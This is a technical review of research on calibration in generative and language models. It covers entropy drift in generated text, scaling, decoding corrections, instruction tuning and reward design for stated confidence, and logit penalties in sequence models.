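GPT-2's next-word predictions were as uncertain as a choice among about 24 equally likely words when it continued real text, and among about 61 when it continued its own. Braverman and colleagues used *New York Times* articles as the real text because OpenAI hadn't published GPT-2's training or validation data. The entropy of its predictions rose gradually as the generated text got longer.

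They also proved that a low log loss gives little protection against this. If a model's log loss exceeds the lowest possible value by $\varepsilon$ per word, the vocabulary has $M$ words and the text has $T$ words, the gap per word between log loss and entropy can be as large as

$$\sqrt{2\varepsilon(T+1)}\left(\ln M+\frac{\ln(1/\varepsilon)}{T}\right),$$

after a small adjustment that keeps every probability above zero. Since no entropy can exceed $\ln M$ per word, the bound becomes useless once $\varepsilon$ is around $1/T$.

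In one of their examples, a model writes perfectly but has a 1 in $T$ chance at each word of switching permanently to random words. For a text of $T$ = 1,000 words, this flaw raises the log loss on real text by about 0.001 per word, which would move a perplexity of 23.70 to about 23.72. Yet about 63% of the generated texts switch to random words before they end, and about 37% of all the generated words are random. The switch never happens in real text, so the loss reflects its small probability but not the random words that follow it.

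### Why larger models improve so slowly

Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, asked whether the problem would disappear in larger models. They began with a simplified theory of how generation goes wrong. A model counts the tokens in a training set of size $m$ and generates new ones in proportion to their counts. It continues normally until it generates a token that appeared only once in training, after which all later tokens come from a distribution with higher entropy.

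If the chance of generating such a rare token is $q$ per step, the excess entropy at step $t$ is roughly proportional to $qt$. The total excess over a text therefore grows roughly with the square of its length.

The value of $q$ depends on how common rare tokens are. Word frequencies roughly follow a power law, where the $i$-th most common word has a frequency proportional to $1/i^\alpha$. The expected share of training tokens that appeared exactly once is then proportional to

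$$m^{1/\alpha-1}.$$

With $\alpha=1.5$, ten times as much data cuts this share by a factor of 2.2. When $\alpha$ is close to 1, more data hardly reduces it, because the extra data keeps adding new rare words.

Cao and colleagues measured an $\alpha$ of 0.92 for Wikipedia articles, 1.11 for stories and 1.5 for solutions to programming problems. They then tested 19 base models, which had not yet been trained to follow instructions, from the Pythia, Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families. The models ranged from 410 million to about 70 billion parameters. Each continued 5,000 texts per dataset from a 128-token opening, with samples limited to 1,024 tokens.

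Log loss on real text stayed level or fell slightly at later positions, while entropy on the models' own text kept rising. Cao and colleagues fitted a power law relating the gap between them to model size, and found an exponent of around −0.05 for the two kinds of prose and around −0.3 for code. At those exponents, making a model 100 times as large shrinks the gap by only about 20% for prose, but by about 75% for code.

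The ordering agrees with the theory, but three datasets are too few to confirm it, as Cao and colleagues acknowledge. Two of the three are prose, so the evidence is a single contrast between prose and code. The exponents also varied by model family. On prose, they were about 0 for Llama 2 and Pythia but about −0.13 for the newer Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. A theory based only on word frequencies doesn't explain this difference. Cao and colleagues suspect that the newer families trained on better and less varied data in the later stages, but they couldn't check this because only Pythia's training details are public.

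### The cost of cutting off the tail

Language models can nevertheless write long, coherent texts, partly because users rarely sample from the full distribution. Common methods keep only the $k$ most likely tokens at each step (top-k), keep the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen value (top-p), or lower the temperature, which makes likely tokens even more likely. All three reduce the chance that the model generates a rare token and then continues incoherently.

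These methods make the text more coherent but less varied. Cao and colleagues measure variety by log loss on human text, because a model can keep that loss low only by giving some probability to everything people write. If a method sets a token's probability to zero, the loss is infinite for any human text containing that token. When Cao and colleagues lowered the temperature in steps from 1 to 0.8, entropy fell and log loss rose. The temperature that closed the gap between entropy and log loss was similar for large and small models, as expected if model size has little effect on the gap.

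Instruction tuning generally had the same two effects, and left the entropy of the largest models too low. Llama 3 was an exception, but Cao and colleagues suspect this was due to a technical fault in how they processed its text.

Enlarging the logits is the reverse of temperature scaling for an overconfident classifier, which shrinks them. It is meant to compensate for errors that appear only when the model reads its own output, but it worsens next-token probabilities that were already reasonable on real text.

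### Correcting for what comes next

In principle, a model can be made entropy calibrated without increasing its log loss. Braverman and colleagues proved that we can do this by raising the probability of each *whole* sequence to a power, rescaling so that the probabilities add up to 1, and choosing the power that minimises log loss. But the rescaling requires a sum over all possible sequences, which is impossible to compute and is the reason Monte Carlo estimates were necessary.

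Cao and colleagues replace it with an approximation that works one token at a time:

$$\tilde p(y_t\mid y_{<t})\ \propto\ \exp\big\{(1+\alpha_t)\ln\hat p(y_t\mid y_{<t})-\alpha_t\,H_{\text{future}}(y_{\le t})\big\}.$$

The last term is the entropy of everything the model would generate after choosing $y_t$. When $\alpha_t$ is positive, a token becomes less likely if it tends to lead to incoherent text, while a rare token that leads to coherent text loses less probability. Ordinary temperature reduction has only the first term, so it penalises rare tokens regardless of what would follow them.

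Computing future entropy exactly takes too much computation, so the method uses a predictor for it. Working backwards from the last position, it chooses $\alpha_t$ to minimise log loss at each position, then fits the predictor for the position before. The main assumption is that some efficient learning procedure can predict future entropy on new text with an average error of at most $\delta$. If it can, and each $\alpha_t$ is within $\varepsilon$ of its optimum, the gap over $T$ tokens is at most $2T\delta+\sum_t(1+\alpha_t)\varepsilon$, and log loss doesn't rise.

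This proves that the trade-off is avoidable under that assumption, but the method isn't usable because it needs a separate predictor for each position and each candidate token. For 1,000 positions and a vocabulary of 50,000, that would mean 50 million predictors. Cao and colleagues didn't test how well a neural network can predict future entropy.

Looking only a few tokens ahead is more practical. Braverman and colleagues looked one word ahead with an LSTM, and the perplexity of its generated text fell by almost 20 points. Ahmed and Singh (2026), in *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning*, looked four tokens ahead and computed the entropy only for candidates that could still be selected. The entropy of their generated text followed the target much more closely than with top-k or top-p sampling. The guarantees for these short-range versions are weaker, because they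 cover tokens sampled after real text and don't extend to a model that has been conditioning on its own output for hundreds of tokens.

With Ahmed and Singh's method, the model also correctly answered 85% of a random subset of school-level maths problems from a standard test, compared with 79% when it always chose the most likely token. All the percentages they report are consistent with a subset of 82 problems, which would make the difference five problems.

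### What entropy calibration and ECE leave out

Cao and colleagues derive entropy calibration from ordinary calibration by replacing whether the top class was correct with log loss, and by no longer grouping predictions by confidence. Removing the groups loses a lot of information because it leaves only one comparison between two overall averages.

A model can therefore pass the entropy test with very poor probabilities. If an event happens 90% of the time and a model always gives it 50%, the model's entropy and log loss are both $\ln 2$, or 0.693, so the gap is zero even though the ECE is 0.40.

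A model can also have calibrated marginal probabilities but wrong conditional ones. Suppose a model predicts two independent tosses of a fair coin and expects the second toss to match the first 95% of the time. It still gives heads a marginal probability of 50% on each toss, so the ECE for marginals is zero, but its entropy is 0.89 nats and its log loss is 2.22 nats. Checking marginals can't detect errors in how entries depend on each other, although checking the probability of the second toss given the first would detect this one.

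The sampled futures in Yang and colleagues' experiment were too similar, while the text sampled from base language models was too varied. These findings are compatible because Yang and colleagues' network saw the same outcomes 200 times, which encourages oversized logits, whereas a language model generates hundreds of tokens from a huge vocabulary and has many chances to make an error. Yang and colleagues didn't measure entropy, and Cao and colleagues didn't measure ECE, so these experiments don't show whether a single model might be both overconfident in the early entries and too random in the later ones.

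## Do larger generative models show the same pattern?

Yang and colleagues trained a small network for 200 passes over the same data. Developers pretrain large language models on huge collections of text, most of which they use only once. They then fine-tune the model on example answers and often add reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded responses more likely. Each stage affects calibration differently, and the result also depends on which of the model's probabilities we check.

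Suppose we ask a language model for the capital of Australia. It gives a probability to every token that could start its response, and pretraining adjusts these probabilities directly. We can also sample 50 responses, and if 35 of them name Canberra, Canberra's share is 70%. Or we can ask the model how confident it is, and it may write "95%". These three numbers can differ, and training can improve one while making another worse. The sampled share and the stated confidence are usually treated as probabilities that the model's answer is correct.

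### Next-token probabilities during pretraining

Durai (2025) reported a small rise in next-token ECE during training in *Phases of Uncertainty*. Durai trained GPT-2 for 3,000 updates on WikiText-2, about two million words of Wikipedia articles, and repeated the run with five random seeds. Average ECE was 0.0049 in the first half of training and 0.0058 in most of the second half. Predictions also became slightly more confident in every run. On news articles outside the training data, ECE rose from about 0.033 to 0.040.

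The rise on Wikipedia text is less than a tenth of a percentage point, too small to matter for any decision. Durai also tested for statistical significance by comparing successive checkpoints, which are nearly the same model and so provide little independent evidence. The measure of confidence was already above 99% of its final value in the first half of training, which suggests that the models started from GPT-2's published weights. In that case the experiment tests further training on a small corpus, where reusing data is more likely, and provides little evidence about pretraining from scratch. Durai did not measure AUC.

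In a more controlled setting, Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues found that next-token ECE fell during pretraining (*When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, 2025). They trained a 12-layer transformer on sentences from artificial grammars. Each sentence began as a single symbol and grew over five rounds, each of which randomly replaced every symbol with two or three others. Each round used one of two sets of rules, so there were 32 possible grammars. Test loss fell along with ECE, and at the end of training the model's confidence closely matched its accuracy.

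But good next-token calibration didn't guarantee good sequences. In some runs, half the training sentences began with labels that identified the grammar. When tested without labels, these models had nearly the same loss and ECE as models that had never seen any. Yet when given the first five tokens of a sentence to continue, the models trained with all five labels produced no grammatical sentences, while 81% of the sentences from models trained without labels were grammatical. When the models were given the first 50 tokens, the difference almost disappeared.

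### Why sampled answers can be calibrated

Most users care about the answer, not its individual tokens. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) therefore sampled 50 responses to each question and grouped those with the same meaning, so that "Canberra" and "It's Canberra" counted as one answer. The largest group's share of the responses is a Monte Carlo estimate of the model's probability of giving that answer, like the probabilities in Yang and colleagues' experiment. A model is semantically calibrated if these shares match how often the most common answer is right.

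Pretraining does not directly target semantic calibration. Nakkiran and colleagues explain it with a result by Błasiok and colleagues that a simple correction would lower a miscalibrated model's loss. Suppose that when the most common answer has a 70% share, it is right only 60% of the time. Multiplying the probability of every response that gives this answer by $w=0.64$ and rescaling would reduce its share to 60%. The expected loss would fall by about 0.023 nats per question. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly semantically calibrated exactly when no correction of this kind, based only on the most common answer's share, would lower its expected cross-entropy.

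A language model can apply such a correction only one token at a time. Let $g_t$ be the probability that the response will end up giving the top answer, given the question and the first $t$ tokens. The corrected next-token probabilities are then

$$\tilde p(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})=p(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\;\frac{1-g_t+w\,g_t}{1-g_{t-1}+w\,g_{t-1}}.$$

If the first token settles the answer, $g$ rises from 0.7 to 1 and the token's probability falls from 0.70 to 0.60. If the response opens with "The capital is", $g$ stays at 0.7 and the probability of that opening doesn't change. The model therefore needs a good estimate of $g_0$, the chance that it will give this answer, before it writes anything for the correction to work.

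The theory predicts that a base model, which has only been pretrained, should be semantically calibrated when it answers directly. It may not be when it reasons step by step, because it can't predict its final answer before it has done the reasoning. The theory also gives no reason to expect calibration after training on an objective other than cross-entropy. Part of the argument rests on an unproven conjecture that pretraining finds every correction that is easy to learn.

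Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 evaluations on two sets of maths problems and two sets of factual questions, using models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Base models that answered in a word or a sentence were nearly always well calibrated. Small and large ones were about equally well calibrated, and calibration error had no clear relationship with accuracy. These results compare different finished models, so they don't directly test Yang and colleagues' pattern, which concerns a single model at different points in training.

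Base models became underconfident on maths when they reasoned step by step. On school-level problems, the most common answer was almost always right, but it made up well below 100% of the sampled answers. Yang and colleagues' models had the opposite problem, since their sampled futures were too similar.

Nakkiran and colleagues tested the explanation by training small add-ons to predict, from the question alone, how often a model would give each answer. They did this for five model sizes and three response styles. Calibration was worse where the answers were harder to predict, as the theory implies. But most of the badly calibrated cases involved step-by-step reasoning, so this test can't separate predictability from other effects of reasoning.

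The large models most similar to Yang and colleagues' network are those that sample future health records. The one in Akagi and colleagues' hospital study was well calibrated, but that result describes the model at only one point, after training. Testing for the pattern would require AUC and ECE at several points during training.

### Does confidence follow what a model learns?

Wang and colleagues studied pretraining checkpoints of Marin 8B and two Olmo 3 models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters. Their simplest confidence estimate is the total probability of the model's most likely answer, after grouping equivalent wordings. On trivia questions, this estimate had an average AUC of 0.884 for the 7-billion-parameter Olmo model, over checkpoints from 40% to 100% of pretraining.

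Much of that AUC comes from questions that are easy or hard at every checkpoint. When Wang and colleagues used each question's confidence from an earlier checkpoint in place of the later model's, the AUC was still 0.832. They then built "contrast sets" of questions that one checkpoint answered correctly and another got wrong. A fixed estimate of a question's difficulty can't help here, because the question is the same for both checkpoints.

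Exactly one of the two answers is right, so Wang and colleagues adjusted the confidences to take this into account. If the two checkpoints give their answers probabilities of 0.8 and 0.6, the first has a chance of

$$\frac{0.8\times0.4}{0.8\times0.4+0.6\times0.2}\approx0.73$$

of being the correct one, assuming the errors are independent. On the contrast set the AUC was 0.733. The checkpoint with the right answer was the more confident one in about 65% of pairs, when gains and losses of knowledge count equally. Confidence does follow what the model has learned, but much less closely than the overall AUC suggests.

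Wang and colleagues also trained add-ons that made the model state its confidence on a scale from 0 to 9. An add-on trained on the later checkpoints of the smaller Olmo model had an AUC of 0.890 and an ECE of 0.032 on all questions. On the contrast set, AUC was 0.795 and ECE was 0.061. These are averages over several checkpoints, so they don't show whether calibration got better or worse during pretraining.

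Some add-ons were useful on checkpoints they hadn't been trained on. One trained on the checkpoint 10% of the way through pretraining had an AUC of 0.860 there and 0.870 on the final model. Another, trained on the final model, had an AUC of 0.885 there but only 0.671 on the 10% checkpoint. The two performed almost equally well on the final model but must have relied on different features. A high AUC at one checkpoint is therefore weak evidence that the same add-on will work at another.

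### Instruction tuning

After pretraining, developers usually fine-tune a model on examples of instructions paired with good responses. In *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning*, Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested how this affects results on multiple-choice exams. They computed the probability the model assigned to each option and rescaled these probabilities to add up to 1. The table gives accuracy and ECE on an exam in 42 languages, before and after tuning on either of two datasets.

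| Model | Before tuning | After OpenHermes | After Tulu 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 32.6%, ECE 0.051 | 37.2%, ECE 0.317 | 35.9%, ECE 0.185 |
| Mistral 7B | 35.4%, ECE 0.041 | 37.2%, ECE 0.053 | 39.1%, ECE 0.066 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.1%, ECE 0.023 | 43.9%, ECE 0.071 | 44.0%, ECE 0.073 |

Accuracy and ECE rose in all six cases. On a harder exam in 29 languages, accuracy again rose in all six cases, but ECE rose in only four. Mistral's ECE fell from 0.150 to about 0.13. The models also became more confident in languages that were probably missing from the tuning data. In Yoruba, for example, confidence rose with no gain in accuracy.

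This resembles Yang and colleagues' pattern, but it concerns accuracy rather than AUC. A model can pick the right option more often without getting better at distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones.

Instruction tuning harms calibration even though it normally uses cross-entropy. Cross-entropy encourages calibration only on the kind of data in the training set, and the tuning examples were not multilingual exams. Huang and colleagues reduced the damage with label smoothing, which moves a little of the target probability from the correct token to all the others. This lowered ECE in all 12 comparisons.

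Nakkiran and colleagues found that this kind of tuning did less damage to calibration for sampled answers. Of the three versions of Mistral 7B they compared, the base model and the version fine-tuned on example responses were fairly well calibrated. The third, which was also trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO), was much worse. DPO trains a model to favour preferred responses over rejected ones. This is only one family of models, but the result fits their theory, since the DPO objective is not a proper scoring rule.

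### Teaching a model to sample from a given distribution

Fine-tuning can also improve a model's probabilities. In *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026) asked models for random numbers from specified distributions. They call a model calibrated if its samples follow the requested distribution, which is different from having a low ECE on questions with right and wrong answers. Calibration in this sense is still close to what a Monte Carlo estimate requires, because the estimate is only as accurate as the frequencies of the sampled outcomes.

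One of their methods computes the correct probability of every next token. For a random whole number from 1 to 12, with one token per digit, the first token should be "1" with probability 4/12, because four of the numbers start with it. After that "1", the model should assign probability 1/4 each to stopping, "0", "1" and "2". The other method uses ordinary cross-entropy on numbers drawn from the distribution, and draws new ones each time a prompt comes up. Like the fresh outcomes in Liu and colleagues' control, the new draws leave the model little to memorise.

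The two methods worked about equally well. Baldelli and colleagues tested 12 models with 0.6 to 27 billion parameters on 12 types of distribution absent from the training data. The average distance between the sorted samples and where they should have fallen shrank by a median factor of two to four. The models also gave more varied answers to requests such as naming a random city. Some got worse at other tasks, especially arithmetic.

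### Why rewarding correct answers makes a model too certain

Reinforcement learning for maths and programming often gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose that, as far as the model can tell, answer A has a 75% chance of being correct and answer B has a 25% chance. If the model gives A with probability $\pi$ and B otherwise, its expected reward is

$$0.75\,\pi+0.25\,(1-\pi)=0.25+0.5\,\pi.$$

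Expected reward is highest at $\pi=1$, where the model answers A every time even though A is right only 75% of the time. Cross-entropy is lowest at $\pi=0.75$. Training for reward therefore pushes a model towards overconfidence, even if every training question is new. More data would help against memorisation, but it can't solve this problem.

Many laboratories train models with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). For each question, GRPO samples a group of responses, subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward, and divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If six of eight responses are correct, each correct one gets a score of about +0.58 and each wrong one about −1.73. Training makes responses with positive scores more likely and the others less likely. It keeps doing so as long as the group contains both correct and wrong responses, even after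 the model reaches the right level of confidence.

Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, go further, stating that the best strategy must put all its probability on a single response. That is too strong, because if several responses are certain to be correct, any mixture of them earns the full reward. The pressure towards one answer is unavoidable only when some answers are more likely to be correct than others.

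This concentration is a problem when we want to know the alternatives. In *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to diagnose patients from short descriptions, where several diagnoses could be plausible. When they rewarded it for a single correct diagnosis, only 62% of the diagnoses in sets of three samples were distinct. They trained another version to list three diagnoses in one response and rewarded each correct one. Its diagnoses were all distinct, and the average number of correct ones rose from 0.62 to 0.79. But the single diagnosis they would have picked from the set was right in only 42% of cases, down from 50%.

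### AUC and ECE after reinforcement learning

Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO and measured its confidence, which they define as the product of the probabilities of all tokens in a response. Average confidence rose from 0.88 to 0.98 during training. These values are far too high for a product over a long solution, so Ma and colleagues probably used only the final answer or averaged over tokens. They report ECE and a measure of overconfidence that counts only bins where confidence exceeds accuracy. Here are some of their results before and after training.

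| Test | Accuracy | AUC | ECE | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (maths) | 27.5% → 42.5% | 0.750 → 0.736 | 0.461 → 0.370 | 0.431 → 0.505 |
| AMC 2023 (maths) | 63.2% → 76.1% | 0.832 → 0.850 | 0.204 → 0.160 | 0.255 → 0.277 |
| LiveCodeBench v5 (code) | 22.8% → 32.0% | 0.634 → 0.693 | 0.482 → 0.393 | 0.478 → 0.522 |
| HumanEval+ (code) | 90.2% → 94.4% | 0.802 → 0.821 | 0.077 → 0.083 | 0.068 → 0.083 |

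Overconfidence rose on all five maths tests and all three programming tests, but ECE fell on all of them except HumanEval+. AUC fell on four of the maths tests and rose on the programming tests. The paper's text gives a rise in overconfidence from 0.312 to 0.362 for AIME 2024, but its table lists these figures as averages over the five maths tests.

The table also often shows overconfidence larger than ECE, which is impossible under Ma and colleagues' definition of overconfidence as one part of ECE. They may have divided by the number of overconfident predictions instead of all predictions. If so, the rise means that the overconfident predictions became more overconfident on average, while calibration over all predictions improved. Higher accuracy can lower ECE in this way by moving closer to a confidence that remains too high.

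Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) studied stated confidence in *Beyond Binary Rewards*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from several paragraphs, and removed some of the necessary paragraphs so that the model would often have to guess. The "other questions" in the table come from six datasets not used in training.

| Training | Questions | Accuracy | AUC | ECE | Brier score |
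|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | HotpotQA | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Reward for correctness | HotpotQA | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Reward for correctness and calibration | HotpotQA | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 0.21 |
| None (base model) | Other | 53.3% | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.41 |
| Reward for correctness | Other | 53.9% | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Reward for correctness and calibration | Other | 56.2% | 0.68 | 0.21 | 0.21 |

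With a reward for correctness only, ECE on HotpotQA fell from 0.53 to 0.37 because the model was right more often. The final ECE, Brier score and error rate are all 0.37, and the AUC is 0.50, as we would expect if the model claimed to be almost 100% confident in every answer. Its stated confidence had become useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. On the other questions, accuracy hardly changed and ECE rose.

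The average token probability in the same model's HotpotQA answers still helped separate correct answers from wrong ones, with an AUC of 0.72, although its ECE was 0.36. Training had not removed all signs of which answers were likely to be wrong, but the model's stated confidence didn't reflect them. After similar training on maths problems, the token probabilities had an AUC of only 0.52.

### Adding a reward for calibration

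The calibration reward in the table comes from the Brier score. If $a$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $q$ is the stated confidence, the total reward is $a-(q-a)^2$. For an answer with probability $p$ of being correct, the expected reward is

$$p-(q-p)^2-p(1-p)=p^2-(q-p)^2.$$

The model does best by stating $q=p$, which gives an expected reward of $p^2$. Since $p^2$ increases with $p$, it also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be correct. Damani and colleagues prove that any bounded proper scoring rule with a suitable weight has the same effect.

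Cross-entropy doesn't work, because it is unbounded. If the model's stated confidence equals its chance $p$ of being correct, its expected reward is $p-H(p)$, where $H(p)$ is the Shannon entropy. For $p=0.5$ this is 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19. The model could instead get a reward of 0 by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and stating a confidence of 0%. This would earn a higher expected reward than its best answer whenever that answer had less than about a 65% chance of being correct.

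In the HotpotQA experiment, the Brier reward improved both AUC and ECE but reduced accuracy by about one percentage point. Most of the improvement came from the reward, and a smaller part came from prompting the model to discuss its uncertainty. The model trained only for correctness still had an ECE of 0.34 when prompted to analyse its uncertainty, while the model trained with the Brier reward had an ECE of 0.09 without such analysis.

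An alternative is to train a second model to judge the first model's answers. On HotpotQA, such a judge did nearly as well as the calibration reward, with an AUC of 0.66 and an ECE of 0.07. On maths problems, it separated right answers from wrong ones better than the calibration reward did, with an AUC of 0.78 compared with 0.67, and both had an ECE of 0.10. The calibration reward did better on types of questions that neither method had trained on, although confidence remained too high there. The model sometimes gave contradictory answers to the same question in different samples, with confidences that added up to more than 100%.

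Ma and colleagues found a larger loss of accuracy when they tried the Brier reward on Qwen3-8B. Average accuracy on the five maths tests was 56.5%, compared with 60.4% after ordinary GRPO. But asking the GRPO model to state its confidence already lowered its accuracy to 57.4%, so only the remaining 0.9 points are clearly due to the calibration reward.

They attribute this loss to a conflict between the two goals. In an overconfident model, correct responses still tend to have higher confidence than wrong ones. If training lowers average confidence by making high-confidence responses less common, it also makes correct responses less common. This argument depends on each response having a fixed confidence. A model that states its confidence separately can lower it without changing its answer, which is why there is no conflict at the optimum in Damani and colleagues' theorem.

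Ma and colleagues therefore apply the reward for correctness only to the reasoning and answer, and a second reward only to the stated confidence. They compare the confidence with a mixture of the response's own correctness and the share of correct responses in its group. With this method, average accuracy was 60.8% and ECE was 0.128, compared with 0.372 for stated confidence after ordinary GRPO. On AIME 2024, AUC rose to 0.914.

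The second reward is based on absolute error, which encourages false certainty when each prediction is compared with a single outcome. Adding the group's success rate as a target reduces this problem. If six of eight responses are correct, that target is 0.75, so a stated confidence of 100% loses reward even when the response is correct.

### Which results match the pattern

Only HumanEval+ after GRPO matches Yang and colleagues' experiment, in which AUC and ECE both rose. But its ECE rose by only 0.006, which could easily be chance on a small set of programming problems. The other programming tests also match if we use Ma and colleagues' measure of overconfidence instead of ECE. Instruction tuning may match too, since accuracy and ECE usually rose together, but we would need AUC to test this.

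Ordinary reinforcement learning on HotpotQA made the model answer more questions correctly, but its stated confidence no longer distinguished correct answers from wrong ones, and its calibration on unfamiliar questions also got worse. The Brier reward and the separate rewards both raised AUC and lowered ECE. This is the most direct evidence against the pattern, because it shows that discrimination can improve without worsening calibration.

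The evidence that the pattern is general is weakest for pretraining. ECE fell in the grammar experiments, and base models of all sizes were well calibrated when they answered directly. The only contrary evidence is the tiny increase in ECE that Durai found on a small corpus. This fits the explanation that overconfidence comes from training repeatedly on the same outcomes, since pretraining repeats little of its data. The cause is different in reinforcement learning, where a reward for correctness favours certainty no matter how many new questions the model sees.

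## Which training methods hold calibration steady, and at what cost?

If a network becomes overconfident because its logits keep growing as it memorises training outcomes, penalising large logits should help. Yang and colleagues added such a penalty to the sequence model described earlier. It lowered ECE on all six datasets and usually changed AUC very little, but it often made the predicted times until an event less accurate.

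### A separate penalty for each entry

For one training sequence, their loss is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{\ell}\Big[-\ln p(y_i\mid x,y_1,\dots,y_{i-1})+\lambda_i\,\lVert \mathbf z_i\rVert_2\Big].$$

This loss is cross-entropy plus the Seaquest experiment's penalty on the length of the logit vector, now with a coefficient $\lambda_i$ for each entry. A constant penalty uses the same coefficient throughout. The time-dependent version lets the coefficients differ because miscalibration was worst near the start of the sequence.

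The effect is easy to work out when there are only two outcomes. If the logits differ by $z$, their length is at least $|z|/\sqrt2$. Setting the slope of the expected loss to zero shows that the best prediction for an event with true probability $q$ is

$$p=q-\frac{\lambda}{\sqrt2}$$

when $q$ is well above one half. At $\lambda=0.05$, the largest value in the experiment, the penalty moves the best prediction 3.5 percentage points towards 50%, for example from 75% to 71.5%. An outcome that the network has memorised looks certain during training, so its best prediction is 96.5%. Without the penalty it would be 100%, and the logits would grow forever.

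A ceiling of 96.5% is still far above 75%, so it can't alone explain how much calibration improved. The penalty may also slow memorisation, because raising a logit now lowers the total loss only if it reduces cross-entropy by more than it adds to the penalty. Yang and colleagues didn't test this.

The same calculation suggests why a single strength doesn't suit the whole sequence. The games are padded, so "end" is always followed by another "end". With 19 possible values and $\lambda=0.05$, the best penalised probability for an entry that is certain is about 95%. A sampled game would then have about a 5% chance of resuming at each step after it ended. At $\lambda=0.001$ the chance is only 0.1% per step. A constant penalty therefore has to be weak, while a penalty limited to the first few entries can be much stronger.

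### Searching for the coefficients

There were too many combinations of 200 or 300 coefficients to try them all, so Yang and colleagues searched in stages. At each stage they chose whichever of four values (0.001, 0.005, 0.01 or 0.05) gave the lowest ECE for marginal probabilities on validation data, which are sequences held out for such choices.

1. They chose the coefficient for the first entry with all the others at zero, then the coefficient for the second entry, then the third.
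2. They chose one shared value for the entries from the fourth up to a cut-off, and also chose the cut-off.
3. They set all later coefficients to zero.

The resulting penalties are concentrated at the start. In Seaquest, the first three entries have coefficients of 0.05, 0.01 and 0.05, and the rest have none. In Bank Heist, the coefficient is 0.05 for the first entry and 0.01 for the next ten. The longest penalty in any game is Road Runner's, which covers 21 entries, or 1.4 seconds of play. FaceMed's penalty lasts until year 50, but by then it is a tenth as strong as at the start. Some of the final cut-offs, such as six entries for River Raid and H.E.R.O., aren't among the candidates listed in the paper, so the search must have differed somewhat from the description.

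The search also takes a lot of computation. Trying every candidate would mean training 12 models for the first three coefficients and up to 20 more for the shared value and the cut-off, compared with only four models for a constant penalty.

The search selected a constant penalty of 0.001 on all six datasets. This was the weakest value available, so an even weaker one might have done better. The comparison below may therefore make the constant penalty look worse than it is.

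### Calibration improves much more than AUC changes

Each cell gives the results for marginal probabilities with no penalty, the constant penalty and the time-dependent penalty, in that order.

| Dataset | ECE | AUC | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seaquest | 0.0435 / 0.0365 / 0.0277 | 0.867 / 0.863 / 0.868 | 1.06 / 0.82 / 0.67 |
| River Raid | 0.0583 / 0.0474 / 0.0388 | 0.645 / 0.628 / 0.635 | 1.20 / 1.03 / 0.86 |
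| Bank Heist | 0.0559 / 0.0399 / 0.0148 | 0.694 / 0.693 / 0.678 | 1.19 / 0.89 / 0.76 |
| H.E.R.O. | 0.0947 / 0.0352 / 0.0481 | 0.679 / 0.704 / 0.716 | 1.13 / 0.72 / 0.69 |
| Road Runner | 0.0779 / 0.0303 / 0.0204 | 0.691 / 0.690 / 0.682 | 1.16 / 0.63 / 0.53 |
| FaceMed | 0.1503 / 0.0974 / 0.0757 | 0.753 / 0.761 / 0.761 | 1.69 / 1.01 / 0.91 |

The time-dependent penalty cut ECE by between a third and three quarters. AUC fell slightly in River Raid, Bank Heist and Road Runner, though the drop in Road Runner was smaller than the variation between training runs. The largest drop was 0.016, in Bank Heist. AUC rose by 0.037 in H.E.R.O.

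On H.E.R.O., the constant penalty had a lower ECE than the time-dependent penalty (0.035 compared with 0.048), although Yang and colleagues write that the time-dependent penalty had the lowest ECE on every dataset. H.E.R.O. also had the higher learning rate, which may have changed how strong the penalty needed to be.

The time-dependent penalty reduced cross-entropy by 29% to 55%, but the Brier score by only 4% to 12%. The penalty mainly removes extreme probabilities, and cross-entropy penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily than the Brier score does. On FaceMed, cross-entropy fell to 0.91, which made the model better than one that gives each of the three states equal probability (1.10). But its probabilities still typically differed from the true ones by 17 percentage points, compared with 18 before.

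The results for conditional probabilities are similar. The time-dependent penalty reduced ECE on all six datasets, for example from 0.087 to 0.021 in Road Runner and from 0.149 to 0.089 in FaceMed. The constant penalty again did better in H.E.R.O. (0.042 compared with 0.065) and about as well in Seaquest. The search for coefficients used only marginal probabilities, so these results are evidence that the coefficients also work for questions they weren't chosen for, although the conditions in this experiment were mild.

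### AUC can rise while ECE stays low

The learning curves are the most relevant evidence on whether better discrimination has to damage calibration. Without a penalty, AUC and ECE tended to rise together over the 200 epochs. Yang and colleagues report that with the time-dependent penalty, the model stayed calibrated while its discrimination kept improving. They describe the same pattern for conditional probabilities, and coverage of the true times was also much better.

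The network, data and number of epochs were the same in both cases, so the trade-off can't be an unavoidable result of learning to discriminate. ECE was low partly because the search selected coefficients for low ECE. The search did not favour high AUC, but AUC still ended close to its unpenalised level.

The penalty also makes it easier to choose which epoch's model to keep, because a late model ranks well and, with the penalty, is less overconfident.

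### Better coverage, but often less accurate times

The penalty had a clearer downside when predicting the time until an event. The cells again give the results for no penalty, the constant penalty and the time-dependent penalty. Width and error are multiples of the average true time.

| Dataset | Coverage of 90% intervals | Average width | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seaquest | 34% / 44% / 71% | 0.74 / 0.94 / 2.17 | 0.462 / 0.454 / 0.530 |
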